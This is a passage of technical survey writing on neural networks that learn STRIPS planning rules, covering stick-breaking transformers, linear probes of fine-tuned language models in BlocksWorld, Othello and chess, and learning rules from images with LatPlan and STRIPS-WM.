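*Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024) adapted this form of attention to large language models, after *ModuleFormer* (2023) had used it at a smaller scale. The aim was to address a weakness of softmax attention, which can give weight to an older match when a newer one exists. In a test where sequences repeatedly assign new values to the same variables and then ask for the current value, a two-layer network with stick-breaking attention handled up to 192 variables, compared with 128 for a softmax network of the same size. In a language model with a training window of 2,048 tokens, predictions kept improving on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. However, training processed 29% fewer tokens per day.

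The current value of a variable, like the truth of an atom in STRIPS, depends only on the last action that changed it. Núñez-Molina and colleagues' second network, the Stick-Breaking Transformer, uses this similarity but has nothing else about STRIPS built in. It is a standard transformer with several layers, each with several heads and a feed-forward network, and it learns its own representation of each action. The researchers only replaced softmax with stick-breaking and removed the position encodings, which normally mark where each symbol is in the sequence. No head is assigned to a particular atom, and no parameter represents a precondition or an effect.

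### Extracting rules from the networks

Extraction is simple for the STRIPS Transformer. The researchers round each number to 0 or 1, then read the preconditions from the queries and the effects from the keys and values. An action with key 1 deletes the atom if its value is 1 and adds it if its value is 0.

The resulting atoms may differ from the familiar ones. In one eight-block run, the learned rule for stack(A, B) requires clear(B) and two unfamiliar atoms, p80 and p99. It adds on(A, B) and handempty, and deletes clear(B) and p99. Atom p99 probably corresponds to holding(A). Unlike the true rule, the learned rule does not add clear(A). This omission would be harmless if the learned rules for lifting A never delete clear(A), because none of the 128 actions stacks a block on itself.

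A planner also needs to know which learned atoms correspond to those in the problem it has to solve. The setup actions help because init-p, for example, adds exactly the learned atom that stands for p. The researchers also add test actions at the end of each trace. Test-p has p as its only precondition and changes nothing, so judging whether test-p is possible amounts to judging whether p is true. The researchers fix the rules for all these extra actions in advance in the STRIPS Transformer, while the Stick-Breaking Transformer has to learn them.

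The researchers cannot read rules from the Stick-Breaking Transformer's parameters, so they reconstruct states from its predictions. After every prefix of a training trace, they add each test-p in turn and count p as true if the network rates test-p more than 50% likely to be possible. Eight-block BlocksWorld has 81 atoms, so 100,000 traces averaging 25 domain actions would require around 210 million predictions. The reconstruction produces traces with complete states, like those that SAM and the other learners in the previous section receive.

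The method then derives the rules from simple statistics. An atom is a precondition of an action if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences. It is an add effect if the most frequent outcome was a change from false to true, and a delete effect if the most frequent outcome was the reverse. The 95% threshold makes the method robust to occasional errors in the reconstructed states. The precondition rule is otherwise similar to SAM's, since it includes every atom that was nearly always true, whether or not the action needs it.

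### Training and test data

The five domains are BlocksWorld, Ferry, the sliding-tile puzzle, Logistics, and Maze, in which an agent walks through a grid. Each comes in two sizes. For example, BlocksWorld has five or eight blocks, and Logistics has either three cities with two packages or five cities with four packages. The smaller versions have fewer than 50 atoms, and the larger ones have between 50 and 100.

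The 100,000 training traces had up to 50 domain actions each, and the 200,000 test traces had up to 200. In the 7×7 maze, however, the network needed training traces of up to 200 actions to learn successfully, and the test traces had up to 400. Each action in the training traces was equally likely to be possible or impossible. Half of the test traces contained only possible actions, and the other half ended in a single impossible one.

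Impossible actions don't change the state, so the longest training traces contain only about 25 state changes on average, while the longest test traces contain 200. The longest test traces therefore have about eight times as many state changes as the longest training traces, but only four times as many actions.

A trace counts as correct only if the network is right about every action in it, including the setup and test actions. An average test trace in eight-block BlocksWorld requires about 100 judgments on domain actions and 81 on atoms, so a score of 0.998 corresponds to about one mistake in 90,000 judgments if the mistakes are independent. Scores are averages over three training runs.

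### Results on longer traces

The researchers compared the Stick-Breaking Transformer with two softmax transformers that differ in their position encodings. One uses the sinusoidal encodings of the original transformer, which encode each absolute position with sine and cosine waves. The other uses rotary encodings (RoPE), which represent the distance between two positions. All three networks classified at least 99.4% of their training traces correctly in the larger version of every domain.

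The table shows the networks' accuracy on the test traces and how often a planner found a correct plan using rules extracted from their predictions on those traces.

| Larger version of | Accuracy: stick-breaking | Accuracy: sinusoidal | Accuracy: RoPE | Correct plans: stick-breaking | Correct plans: sinusoidal | Correct plans: RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | .998 | .237 | .363 | 1.00 | .00 | .00 |
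| Ferry | .999 | .258 | .530 | 1.00 | .00 | .25 |
| Sliding tiles | .997 | .253 | .402 | 1.00 | .01 | .02 |
| Maze | .958 | .510 | .578 | .93 | .00 | .00 |
| Logistics | .987 | .281 | .412 | 1.00 | .00 | .32 |

The sinusoidal network apparently failed as soon as traces became longer than those in training. It scored 0.510 in the maze, where half the test traces have no more than 200 actions. It scored between 0.237 and 0.281 in the other four domains, where test lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 200 and about a quarter of the traces have no more than 50 actions. These scores are close to what a network would get if it were right on every trace of a length seen in training and wrong on every longer one. The RoPE network got somewhat further. Its scores are what a network would get if it were right on every trace up to about 73 actions in BlocksWorld and 106 in Ferry, and wrong on every longer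 one.

The rules extracted from the same softmax networks on *training* traces were much better. With them, the planner solved every test problem in four domains and 98% in the maze, as it did with the rules from the Stick-Breaking Transformer. The networks had therefore tracked the state over up to 50 actions accurately enough for the statistics to recover the rules. Those rules hold for traces of any length, and the planner applies them exactly. On longer traces, however, the states reconstructed from the softmax networks contained too many errors, and the planner solved almost nothing with the rules extracted from them.

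Perfect plans from the extracted rules are evidence that the network judged individual states correctly on the traces used for extraction, but not that it computes its own predictions by applying the rules step by step. A network that did so would not break down at 51 actions. Much of the generalisation comes from the STRIPS format, which assumes that each action always has the same preconditions and effects.

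### Why softmax networks fail on long BlocksWorld traces

BlocksWorld is a well-formed domain, so according to the theorem by Sarrof and colleagues described earlier, ordinary transformers can learn to verify BlocksWorld plans of any length by counting adds and deletes. The softmax networks' failure on this domain therefore needs an explanation.

The theorem assumes an idealised training procedure that always finds the simplest network that fits the data, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. Sarrof and colleagues trained on plans of up to 100 actions and tested on plans of up to 200, a smaller increase than from 50 to 200. They also suggest shifting training sequences by random offsets, so that a network with absolute position encodings learns not to rely on them. In Núñez-Molina and colleagues' training data, domain actions never appear late in a long sequence, so a network can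 depend on their early positions without losing training accuracy.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) describes such partial success as normal. Transformers have generalised from sequences of 50 symbols to 150, and from 40 to 500, but their performance always deteriorates eventually, and the results depend on factors such as the initial weights and the learning rate. The paper also proves that no algorithm can determine in general how long the training sequences must be to ensure length generalisation.

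Stick-breaking attention avoids the need for counting. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which regular languages ordinary transformers can learn from short sequences and extend to longer ones. These transformers cannot extend the task of remembering which of two symbols came last, however many irrelevant symbols follow. Stick-breaking attention does this directly. So although the Stick-Breaking Transformer was given no rules, it succeeds partly because its architecture happens to suit STRIPS.

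### Mazes, Logistics and the amount of data

The maze results show that good predictions do not always lead to good plans. With the shorter encoding and 50 starting states, the Stick-Breaking Transformer classified essentially all test traces of the 7×7 maze correctly, yet the planner solved only 64% of the problems with its rules. With 100 starting states, it solved 99%. In every failure, the planner found no plan, which suggests that the rules included superfluous preconditions. With only 50 starting states, some atoms were probably true almost every time an action occurred, so they passed the 95% rule for preconditions by coincidence. More varied starts removed these coincidences. The problem arose in the extraction step, so it didn't affect the network's own predictions.

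In Logistics, the rules extracted from the Stick-Breaking Transformer solved every problem in both sizes and with every encoding, although the model's accuracy on long traces was as low as 0.978. The extraction method can tolerate a few errors because it takes the most frequent outcome over many examples.

In eight-block BlocksWorld, the Stick-Breaking Transformer needed 1,000 training traces for its rules to solve every problem, 5,000 to classify more than 90% of long traces correctly, and 100,000 to reach 99.9%. The 1,000 traces contain about 106,000 labels, counting the test actions. By the earlier estimate, a learner that treats every grounded action separately needs about 26,800 bits to specify the rules, so the amount of data the network needed is not unreasonable. SIFT, which shares rules between blocks, needed far less data.

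The plans for eight-block BlocksWorld averaged 27 actions, and the longest had 54. A standard planner, guided by a heuristic that ignores delete effects, found each one in less than a hundredth of a second on average.

### Why the more structured network did worse

The STRIPS Transformer can represent the true rules exactly, and its architecture matches the problem much more closely, but it was harder to train. The table shows averages over three runs for the larger domains, with the prefix that lists the starting atoms.

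| Larger version of | STRIPS Transformer: training accuracy | STRIPS Transformer: accuracy on long traces | STRIPS Transformer: correct plans | Stick-Breaking Transformer: correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | .544 | .286 | .53 | 1.00 |
| Ferry | .742 | .538 | .28 | 1.00 |
| Sliding tiles | .986 | .650 | .63 | 1.00 |
| Maze | .158 | .021 | .00 | .98 |
| Logistics | .959 | .902 | .88 | 1.00 |

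Most of the network's errors already show up in its training accuracy, so it is failing to fit the data, not only to generalise. Results also varied a lot between runs. In eight-block BlocksWorld, the best run reached a training accuracy of 0.979 and solved 94% of the planning problems. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that gradient descent gets stuck in poor solutions more easily in this network. Its training accuracy was lower with fewer traces, which is consistent with their suspicion because a smaller dataset is usually easier to fit.

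The network had learned well on the smaller problems of the preliminary study, where it had as many heads as there were atoms. With three blocks, it fitted the training data perfectly in all ten runs at every dataset size. Its average accuracy on longer test traces was 0.61 with 50 training traces, because many sets of rules fit so few traces, and 0.998 with 2,000.

With 100 starting states and eight blocks, the STRIPS Transformer correctly classified all of its training traces and 99.6% of the long test traces, but 9% of the plans made with its rules contained an impossible action. As in the previous section, searching for a plan exposes errors that random traces seldom reveal. The Stick-Breaking Transformer's rules never led to an impossible action in any of the reported tests, and its few failures were problems for which no plan was found.

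### How much the training data reveal

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, the rules are learned "from action traces alone". This is true in that the networks never receive the states between actions, but the training data contain much more than a list of actions.

Each action is labelled possible or impossible, and about half of the training actions are impossible. A labelled failure can prove that a precondition is necessary, which successful actions never can, as the previous section explained. At the start of the Sussman anomaly, 16 of the 18 actions are impossible, but only pick-up(A) is impossible solely because a block is not clear. One such example rules out a version of pick-up that doesn't require the block to be clear.

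Ordinary next-token training provides no such labels, so a language model has to infer which actions are impossible from their absence in the data. If the data come from a random walk that chooses equally among the legal actions, this can work in principle, because the training loss is lowest when the model gives those actions equal probability and all others none. SIFT also shows that legal sequences can be enough to learn BlocksWorld. But if the data are a planner's solutions, a legal action that never helps looks the same as an illegal one, because neither appears. The networks' success with labelled random traces is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on plans alone would learn which actions are possible. Those networks' training procedure also uses the labels to hide failed actions from later ones, which ordinary training could not do if its data contained unmarked failures.

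In eight-block BlocksWorld, the test actions at the end of every training trace for the Stick-Breaking Transformer list all 81 atoms and in effect label each one true or false, so the network receives the complete final state. With the longer prefix, it also receives the complete starting state. Training traces have between 0 and 50 domain actions, with all lengths equally likely, so about 2,000 of the 100,000 have exactly one. In about half of those the action is possible, and the trace then shows the whole state before and after it. SAM recovered the BlocksWorld rules from 13 actions of this kind. The network doesn't share rules between blocks as SAM does, but about 1,000 such examples still amount to almost eight for each grounded action.

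Without the test actions, the Stick-Breaking Transformer's accuracy on long eight-block traces fell from 0.998 to 0.951 with the longer prefix, and from 0.985 to 0.871 with 100 starting states. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suggest that the test actions push the network to track each atom separately. Without them, this method also could not reconstruct states, and the network would only classify traces. The STRIPS Transformer comes closer to the claim, because in the preliminary study it learned rules for two and three blocks from labelled actions, without setup or test actions.

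A language model trained on ordinary sequences has no built-in action that reveals whether block A is clear. To find out what such a model represents, researchers must supply their own list of atoms and look for them in the model's activations, as the studies of fine-tuned models in the next section do.

The study also claims generalisation to exponentially many unseen starting states and goals. Eight-block BlocksWorld has 695,417 states, and the training traces contain about 1.25 million possible actions, so they pass through nearly twice as many states as exist, counting repeats. A starting state that is new in a test may well have occurred in the middle of a training trace. Five-block BlocksWorld has only 866 states, and the training traces must have covered practically all of them. The test is still meaningful because the network has to work out the state from a new sequence each time,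 but it mainly tests tracking known states over longer sequences.

Finally, each network learns a fixed set of blocks and has no representation for the 34 new actions that a ninth block would add. After extraction, the researchers obtain the correct lifted rule for stack(A, B) by replacing A and B with variables, but this requires knowing which blocks each action involves, information the network lacks. SIFT could not replace the network here, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of action types, and without object names there are 128 types instead of four.

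Ordinary next-token training has one advantage over the study's setup. A language model that reads "stack A on B" receives the action and block names as separate symbols, so it could in principle learn one rule for all blocks.

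## What language models fine-tuned on plans represent

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned gemma2-9b-instruct on plans. This openly available language model has about nine billion parameters and reads action names and block names as separate symbols. Each training example is a text with a goal, a starting state and a sequence of legal actions, in a notation close to PDDL. The model learns only to predict the next token. Its training data contain no illegal actions and no labels, whereas the networks in the previous section learned from traces with a label on every action.

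Emami and colleagues looked for a world model in the network's activations and in its output. They tested whether the activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, contain the truth values of atoms and the legality of actions. They also tested whether the model gives legal actions higher probabilities than illegal ones. This second test is close to Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, but covers only the next action.

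The BlocksWorld problems have three to five blocks. Emami and colleagues also used a simplified version of Logistics without trucks, in which one airplane carries three or four packages between two cities.

### Three kinds of training plan

The first training set consists of plans that the planner Fast Downward produced for randomly generated problems. The paper calls the plans optimal, although the planner's heuristic search does not necessarily return the shortest plan.

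The second consists of random walks of two to five legal actions, each chosen uniformly at random from those available. The state where a walk stops becomes the goal, and the next walk starts there. These walks often backtrack, for example by lifting a block and putting it down again. In a sample of somewhat longer walks, the number of different states in the median plan was only 80% of the plan's length.

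For the third set, the researchers changed the walks so that no walk revisits a state. The paper calls this method "random walk++".

They generated 80,190 BlocksWorld plans from random walks, 60,962 from walks without repeats and 21,851 with the planner. They then discarded random-walk plans until all three sets were the same size, so that differences between the models could not come from the amount of data. They did the same for Logistics.

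The fine-tuned models solved an average of 99.2% of the 166 held-out problems in each domain. The lowest score was 97%, for random walks in BlocksWorld.

Other versions of the model learned from plans with the full state written out after every action. This made the texts much longer, and the results were worse, although it might be expected to help with tracking the state. When trained on random walks, these versions reached the goal in 75% of BlocksWorld problems, with large differences between runs. In Logistics they reached it in only 5%, although 97% of their plans contained only legal actions. Adding back some of the discarded plans raised their average success rate to 97%.

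### Why the held-out problems contain no new states

Emami and colleagues report that the random-walk plans for BlocksWorld have 1,013 different goal states. They do not comment on the number, but it equals the total number of BlocksWorld states with three, four and five blocks. By the state-count formula given earlier, these number 22, 125 and 866. The random walks therefore ended at least once in every one of these states.

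The Logistics figure appears to have the same explanation. If each of the two cities has two locations, the airplane can be in four places, and each package can be in one of those places or in the airplane. That gives 4 × 5³ = 500 states with three packages and 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 with four. The total, 3,000, matches the paper's rounded number of goal states.

Both counts are from before the researchers reduced the datasets. The reduction probably made little difference to coverage in BlocksWorld. Even if each of the 21,851 remaining plans had only two actions, together they would visit more than 65,000 states, counting repeats, or about 65 for each possible state.

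A held-out problem is therefore a new pair of start and goal, and rarely contains a new state. There are about 765,000 possible pairs, so the model cannot have memorised a plan for each. But a table of which actions are legal in each of the 1,013 states would have only 47,696 entries, which is tiny for a network with billions of parameters. The model still has to work out the current state from the text, but it has to follow only a few changes, because the prompt gives the starting state and most plans are short.

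The planner's dataset has only 500 different goals. Standard BlocksWorld goals leave the gripper empty, and there are 13 + 73 + 501 = 587 states with an empty gripper, so these plans also cover most of the possible goals.

### Probes in Othello and chess

The method for examining the activations comes from work on board games. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of another network, which they leave unchanged. To predict whether an action is legal from an activation vector h, the probe learns a weight for each number in the vector and computes

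p(legal) = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the probe's weights also work on activations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about legality in a simple form. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that researchers often prefer linear probes because a more complex probe may do part of the computation itself and find features that the network does not use.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for studying how language models track state because the exact state of the board is always known. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, using only the sequence of moves. In Othello, a move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses, so working out a disc's colour requires following the game.

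A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This control measures how much a probe can extract from an untrained network, which still preserves some information about past moves.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information to predict moves. They changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predicted moves then matched the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 with the original activations. The method also worked for boards that cannot occur in a legal game.

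Linear probes had failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A poor probe result can therefore mean that the network stores the information in terms other than those the probe was trained to predict.

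Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, got similar results from a network trained on 16 million human chess games. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares, compared with 74.7% on a network with random weights. Karvonen then removed a piece from the network's internal board by subtracting the corresponding vector from its activations, and 92% of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece. Without the subtraction, 41% were legal on that board, mostly because the network often moved the missing piece.

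### What the probes found in BlocksWorld

Emami and colleagues had each fine-tuned model write plans for held-out problems and kept only the plans in which every action was legal. They cut each plan off at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, legal or illegal. The probe's input was the model's activations for the appended action, averaged over its tokens.

More than 90% of these actions are illegal, so the researchers used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the probe's precision and recall for legal actions. A probe that always answered "illegal" would score 0.

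The F1 score for legality was about 1.0 from the middle layers onwards for every kind of training plan. Walks without repeats gave the most consistent results across training runs. Writing out the intermediate states made no clear difference.

The researchers also trained a separate probe for each atom to predict whether it is true after the appended action, and reported the scores for models trained on random walks. The probe for handempty was perfect, but the probes for on(x, y) did poorly. In Logistics, the weakest results were for the location of a package. Emami and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the domain only partially. They found atoms with fewer arguments easier to read, and suggest this may be because some atoms are true about half the time and others rarely.

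This suggestion does not fully explain the BlocksWorld results. Across all five-block states, a given atom on(x, y) is true in 13% of them and a given atom holding(x) in only 8%, yet the probes for on(x, y) did worse.

A different explanation is that some atoms can be read off the last action. The gripper is full after pick-up or unstack and empty after put-down or stack, so a probe that receives the action's tokens can predict handempty from the action's name, and holding(x) from the names of the action and the block. In the simplified Logistics, every action names a location that determines the airplane's position. A probe can therefore score perfectly on these atoms even if the model has tracked nothing. But whether A is on B usually depends on the starting state and earlier actions. The probes for clear and ontable are also better evidence of tracking, because the last action gives no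 information about most of the blocks.

The poor results for on(x, y) are also only weak evidence that the information is missing. At the start of the three-block problem from the first section, unstack(C, A) is legal, and unstack(C, B) is illegal only because C is not on B. A probe could classify legality almost perfectly only if the activations distinguished such cases. The model may compute on(C, B) only when the action it is processing depends on that atom, in which case the activations for other actions would not contain it. A linear probe may also have been trained to predict the wrong variable, as happened in Othello.

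The small dataset is another problem. With 166 plans and one sampled step from each, a probe for a single atom has at most about 133 training examples and 33 test examples. If on(A, B) is true in 13% of the examples, the test set contains about four positive cases.

### Information that a network does not use

Emami and colleagues report no probes of gemma2-9b-instruct before fine-tuning or of a network with random weights, so their conclusion that fine-tuning "enables" the model to encode legality lacks an important comparison. The original model had already been trained on large amounts of text and code, and its activations may have separated legal from illegal actions to some extent before fine-tuning. The researchers cite earlier work in which language models without fine-tuning predicted legality poorly, but that work examined only outputs, and their own results show that outputs and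 activations can disagree.

They also did not intervene on the activations, a limitation they state clearly. In the three-block problem, for example, they could have altered the activations so that a probe classified A as clear, then checked whether the probability of pick-up(A) rose. Without such a test, the probes show only that the information is present. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

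*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe could predict the second line's rhyme word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but it had almost no effect in all the other models they tested, because those models relied on the activations at the end of the first line's last word instead.

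A probe can also find the right state in a network with an incoherent world model. In the Manhattan experiment described earlier, Vafa and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the current intersection. It was right 91% of the time for the network trained on shortest routes and 10% for an untrained one. Yet the trained network rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent.

The evidence from chess is divided. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and let an opponent choose legal moves that were likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent provoked illegal replies from every network, although the better ones predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. It provoked far fewer when it instead chose moves that made the board state read by a probe as inaccurate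 as possible. Most of the illegal replies it did provoke this way were also illegal on the probe's board. Among the networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction on the largest datasets, only 14% to 19% would have been legal on that board.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board state found by the probe plays no causal role in choosing the next move. The apparent contradiction with Karvonen's result may arise because they took activations from the last layer, while Karvonen's most accurate probes were in the middle and later layers. By the last layer, a network may already have computed its move and no longer use the board state. Neither result shows whether the BlocksWorld models use the legality information, because that depends on the network and the layer.

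Evidence also suggests that a network can use a board representation some of the time. Nanda and colleagues found that late in an Othello game, their network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the complete board first became readable. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network probably combines several methods.

### Ranking the legal actions

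The second BlocksWorld test uses the model's own probabilities. At the same random step of each plan, Emami and colleagues computed the average log-probability of the tokens in each possible next action. The model passes if every legal action scores higher than every illegal one. In the three-block problem, the two legal actions would both have to score higher than the other 16.

| Domain and version | Random walks | Walks without repeats | Planner's plans |
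|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| BlocksWorld, states written out | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Logistics, states written out | 79% | 27% | 4% |

The model trained on the planner's plans solved practically every problem but almost never passed this test, and some of its passes may have been automatic. In 150 of the 1,013 BlocksWorld states, the blocks form a single tower and the only legal action is to lift the top one. The models gave their chosen action a probability close to 1, so they would pass in any such state. These states alone could account for the 9%.

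This low score is weak evidence about whether the model can tell which actions are legal. A planner's solutions rarely include legal but unhelpful actions, so a model that has learned these solutions well should give such actions a probability near zero, just like illegal ones. The probes can still distinguish the two from the model's activations. The usefulness of the ranking test therefore depends heavily on whether every legal action is reasonably common in the training data.

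This also explains why walks without repeats did so much worse than ordinary random walks. Every action in both domains can be undone, so after the first step there is always a legal action that returns to the previous state, and a walk without repeats never takes it. A model that learned this pattern perfectly would rank the undoing action with the illegal ones and fail the test. Emami and colleagues also suspect that forbidding these legal actions caused the gap.

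Scores on the ranking test seem to depend on how many of the legal actions in each state the training data contain. Their abstract instead attributes better recovery to broader coverage of the state space. But the two kinds of walk have the same 1,013 goal states, and the version without repeats, which the researchers introduced to improve coverage, scored less than half as well as the other.

Research on board games had led Emami and colleagues to expect an advantage for random data. Li and colleagues' Othello network ranked an illegal move first 0.01% of the time after training on random games, compared with 5.17% after training on championship games. But there were 20 million random games and about 140,000 championship games. Karvonen suspected that the size of the dataset caused the poor results with human games, and the successful chess experiment supports this. Emami and colleagues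 gave all their models the same number of plans, which removed this difference.

In chess, training on random games does not always give better results. Balogh and Jelasity's strongest opponent provoked an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on ten million random games, but in only about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games. Much of that advantage came from familiar positions. When games began with 60 random moves, the opponent succeeded in 86% of games against the network trained on human games. A model trained on purposeful play tends to reach positions like those in its training data, where its errors are less likely to show.

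### Six to ten blocks

A world model made of general rules should work for any number of blocks. Emami and colleagues therefore tested the models on 261 problems with six to ten blocks, without further training. They left out the versions that write down every state, because the texts would have been about 2.5 times as long as any in training.

| Training plans | Measure | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
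|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | Goal reached | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | All actions legal | 72% | 60% | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| Walks without repeats | Goal reached | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| | All actions legal | 53% | 30% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Planner's plans | Goal reached | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| | All actions legal | 64% | 40% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

The random-walk model did best on the ranking test but solved no problems, even though more than half of its plans contained only legal actions. This is partly a failure to plan, which could happen even if a model had learned the rules perfectly. Random walks often double back, so their goals tend to be close to their starting states, and the model saw few examples of working towards a distant goal. Emami and colleagues suggest that the larger problems differ most from this model's training data.

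But on the larger problems, the random-walk model's probabilities also stopped separating legal from illegal actions. The probabilities of the model trained on walks without repeats hardly changed, although its plans became illegal more often as the number of blocks grew. The planner-trained model still failed to separate legal from illegal actions. Its results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points in the share of six-block goals reached.

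For all three models, however, the probes could still separate legal from illegal actions with good accuracy on problems with six to ten blocks. Emami and colleagues interpret this as a mismatch between what the models represent and what they generate. Since they did not probe the original model on these problems, part of this ability may have existed before the fine-tuning.

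## Learning the rules from images

The language models in the previous section read texts that named every block and listed the starting atoms. A robot with a camera has only images, so it has to work out which facts matter for its actions and which rules connect them, and a mistake in one causes mistakes in the other. For example, if its atoms don't record whether a block has another on top, no rule written with those atoms can specify when the block can be lifted.

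Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, introduced LatPlan, which builds its own atoms and list of actions from unlabelled pairs of images. Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, tell the learner which action took place but still leave it to find the atoms. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces*, applied the ROSAME algorithm to images and supplied the predicates, so their learner only has to recognise them.

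| System | What the learner receives | What it learns | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatPlan | Images before and after an unnamed action | Unnamed atoms, unnamed actions, grounded rules | Programs that inspect the pictures of each plan |
| STRIPS-WM | Images before and after a numbered action | Unnamed atoms, one grounded rule per action number | Number of states; plans carried out in the true transition graph |
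| ROSAME on images | Images, named actions, the predicates and their arguments, atoms of the final state | An image classifier and lifted rules | Entry-by-entry comparison with the true rules |

### LatPlan

LatPlan uses an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image and another reconstructs it. The compressed image is a string of bits, each of which serves as an atom. Another network sorts the observed changes into kinds of action. Its design makes each kind switch the same bits on or off wherever it applies, as STRIPS requires. To solve a problem, LatPlan encodes a start image and a goal image, runs an ordinary planner on the bits, and decodes the states along the plan back into pictures.

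The first version handled a sliding-tile puzzle, Towers of Hanoi and Lights Out. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) tested later versions on BlocksWorld, using 30 × 45 pixel images of four cylinders. The learned model had 100 atoms and 2,366 actions, and each action had on average about 42 preconditions and 42 effects. Comparing this model entry by entry with the 27 entries of the true rules would be impractical.

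The researchers tested planning on 40 problems whose goals lay 7 or 14 random moves from the start. A version with makeshift preconditions solved one of them. The final version also learned to predict the state before an action from the state after it, which gives a principled way to find each action's preconditions. It solved up to 34 of the problems. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because for each domain they reported results from the training settings that produced the most valid plans on these same problems.

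### From images to rules in STRIPS-WM

In STRIPS-WM, an encoder turns each image into a short code, which for BlocksWorld consists of five numbers with five possible values each. A second network learns to predict the next image's code from the current code and the action number. The encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same code, so a third network must identify the action from two successive codes. No network reconstructs the image, so the codes can omit details irrelevant to the actions.

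Each code that occurs becomes a node in a graph, and each recorded transition becomes an arrow labelled with its action number. A constraint solver then assigns a string of bits to every node and a STRIPS rule to every action number, subject to three conditions:

- Every recorded action is applicable at the node where it occurred.
- Its effects turn the bits of that node into the bits of the next one.
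- An action that the data never show at a node is not applicable there.

The third condition provides evidence for preconditions that successful actions alone cannot. When Ajith and Chamzas removed it in two table-setting domains, the solver found rules that fitted every recorded transition but used only two distinct states, and no plan worked. When several solutions are equally good, STRIPS-WM chooses the one with the fewest effects and then the fewest preconditions, whereas SAM keeps every precondition that the data allow.

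The solver may break the second or third condition for a penalty, since the graph can contain errors and the data are incomplete. The researchers try different numbers of bits, with 300 seconds of computing time for each, and keep the smallest number that gives a good fit. They then train a classifier to predict the bits from images. To solve a new problem, the classifier converts the start and goal images into bits, and a breadth-first search finds the shortest plan under the learned rules.

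### Reading two of the learned actions

The BlocksWorld in this study has three identical blocks and three columns to stack them in. Only the heights of the columns matter, so there are ten states with an empty gripper and six with a full one. There are 18 actions, the same number as in standard three-block BlocksWorld, but the actions themselves are different. The paper does not explain their numbering, but all the learned rules make sense if the numbers 1 to 9 stand for the bottom, middle and top positions in the three columns.

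The solver needed nine atoms, b0 to b8. Two of the learned actions are:

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick7 | b8 | none | b8 |
| place7 | b4, not b2, not b8 | b8 | none |

Atom b8 is true only when all three blocks are in the first column, so pick7 lifts the top block off a full column. With only three blocks, b8 guarantees all three preconditions of the true unstack rule. That rule has five effects, but the learned rule has only one because none of the nine atoms represents a full gripper.

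Place7 puts a block on top of two others in the first column. Atom b4 is true when that column has at least two blocks, so "b4 and not b8" means exactly two. The remaining block is either in the gripper or in another column. In these states, b2 is true exactly when the gripper is empty, so it can serve as a handempty atom. This does not hold across the whole domain, where b2 is true in five of the ten states with an empty gripper and in one of the six with a full gripper. The rules don't need a separate handempty atom because the number of blocks never changes, so the gripper is empty exactly when the three column heights add up to three.

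The 18 learned rules contain 81 entries (51 preconditions and 30 effects), compared with 27 in the true lifted rules. They describe a graph with only 36 transitions, so at this size the learned rules are no shorter than a list of every transition.

### Results by domain

The other two domains involve setting a table with five distinct objects, such as a mug and a banana, and seven places to put them. One uses simulated images and the other uses photographs.

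| Domain | Actions | Recorded transitions | True states | Nodes in the graph | States after the solver | Atoms | Unrecorded actions still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 18 | 5,000 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Table setting, simulated | 70 | 12,000 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 35 | 9 |
| Table setting, photographs | 64 | 3,000 | 71 | 111 | 71 | 35 | 13 |

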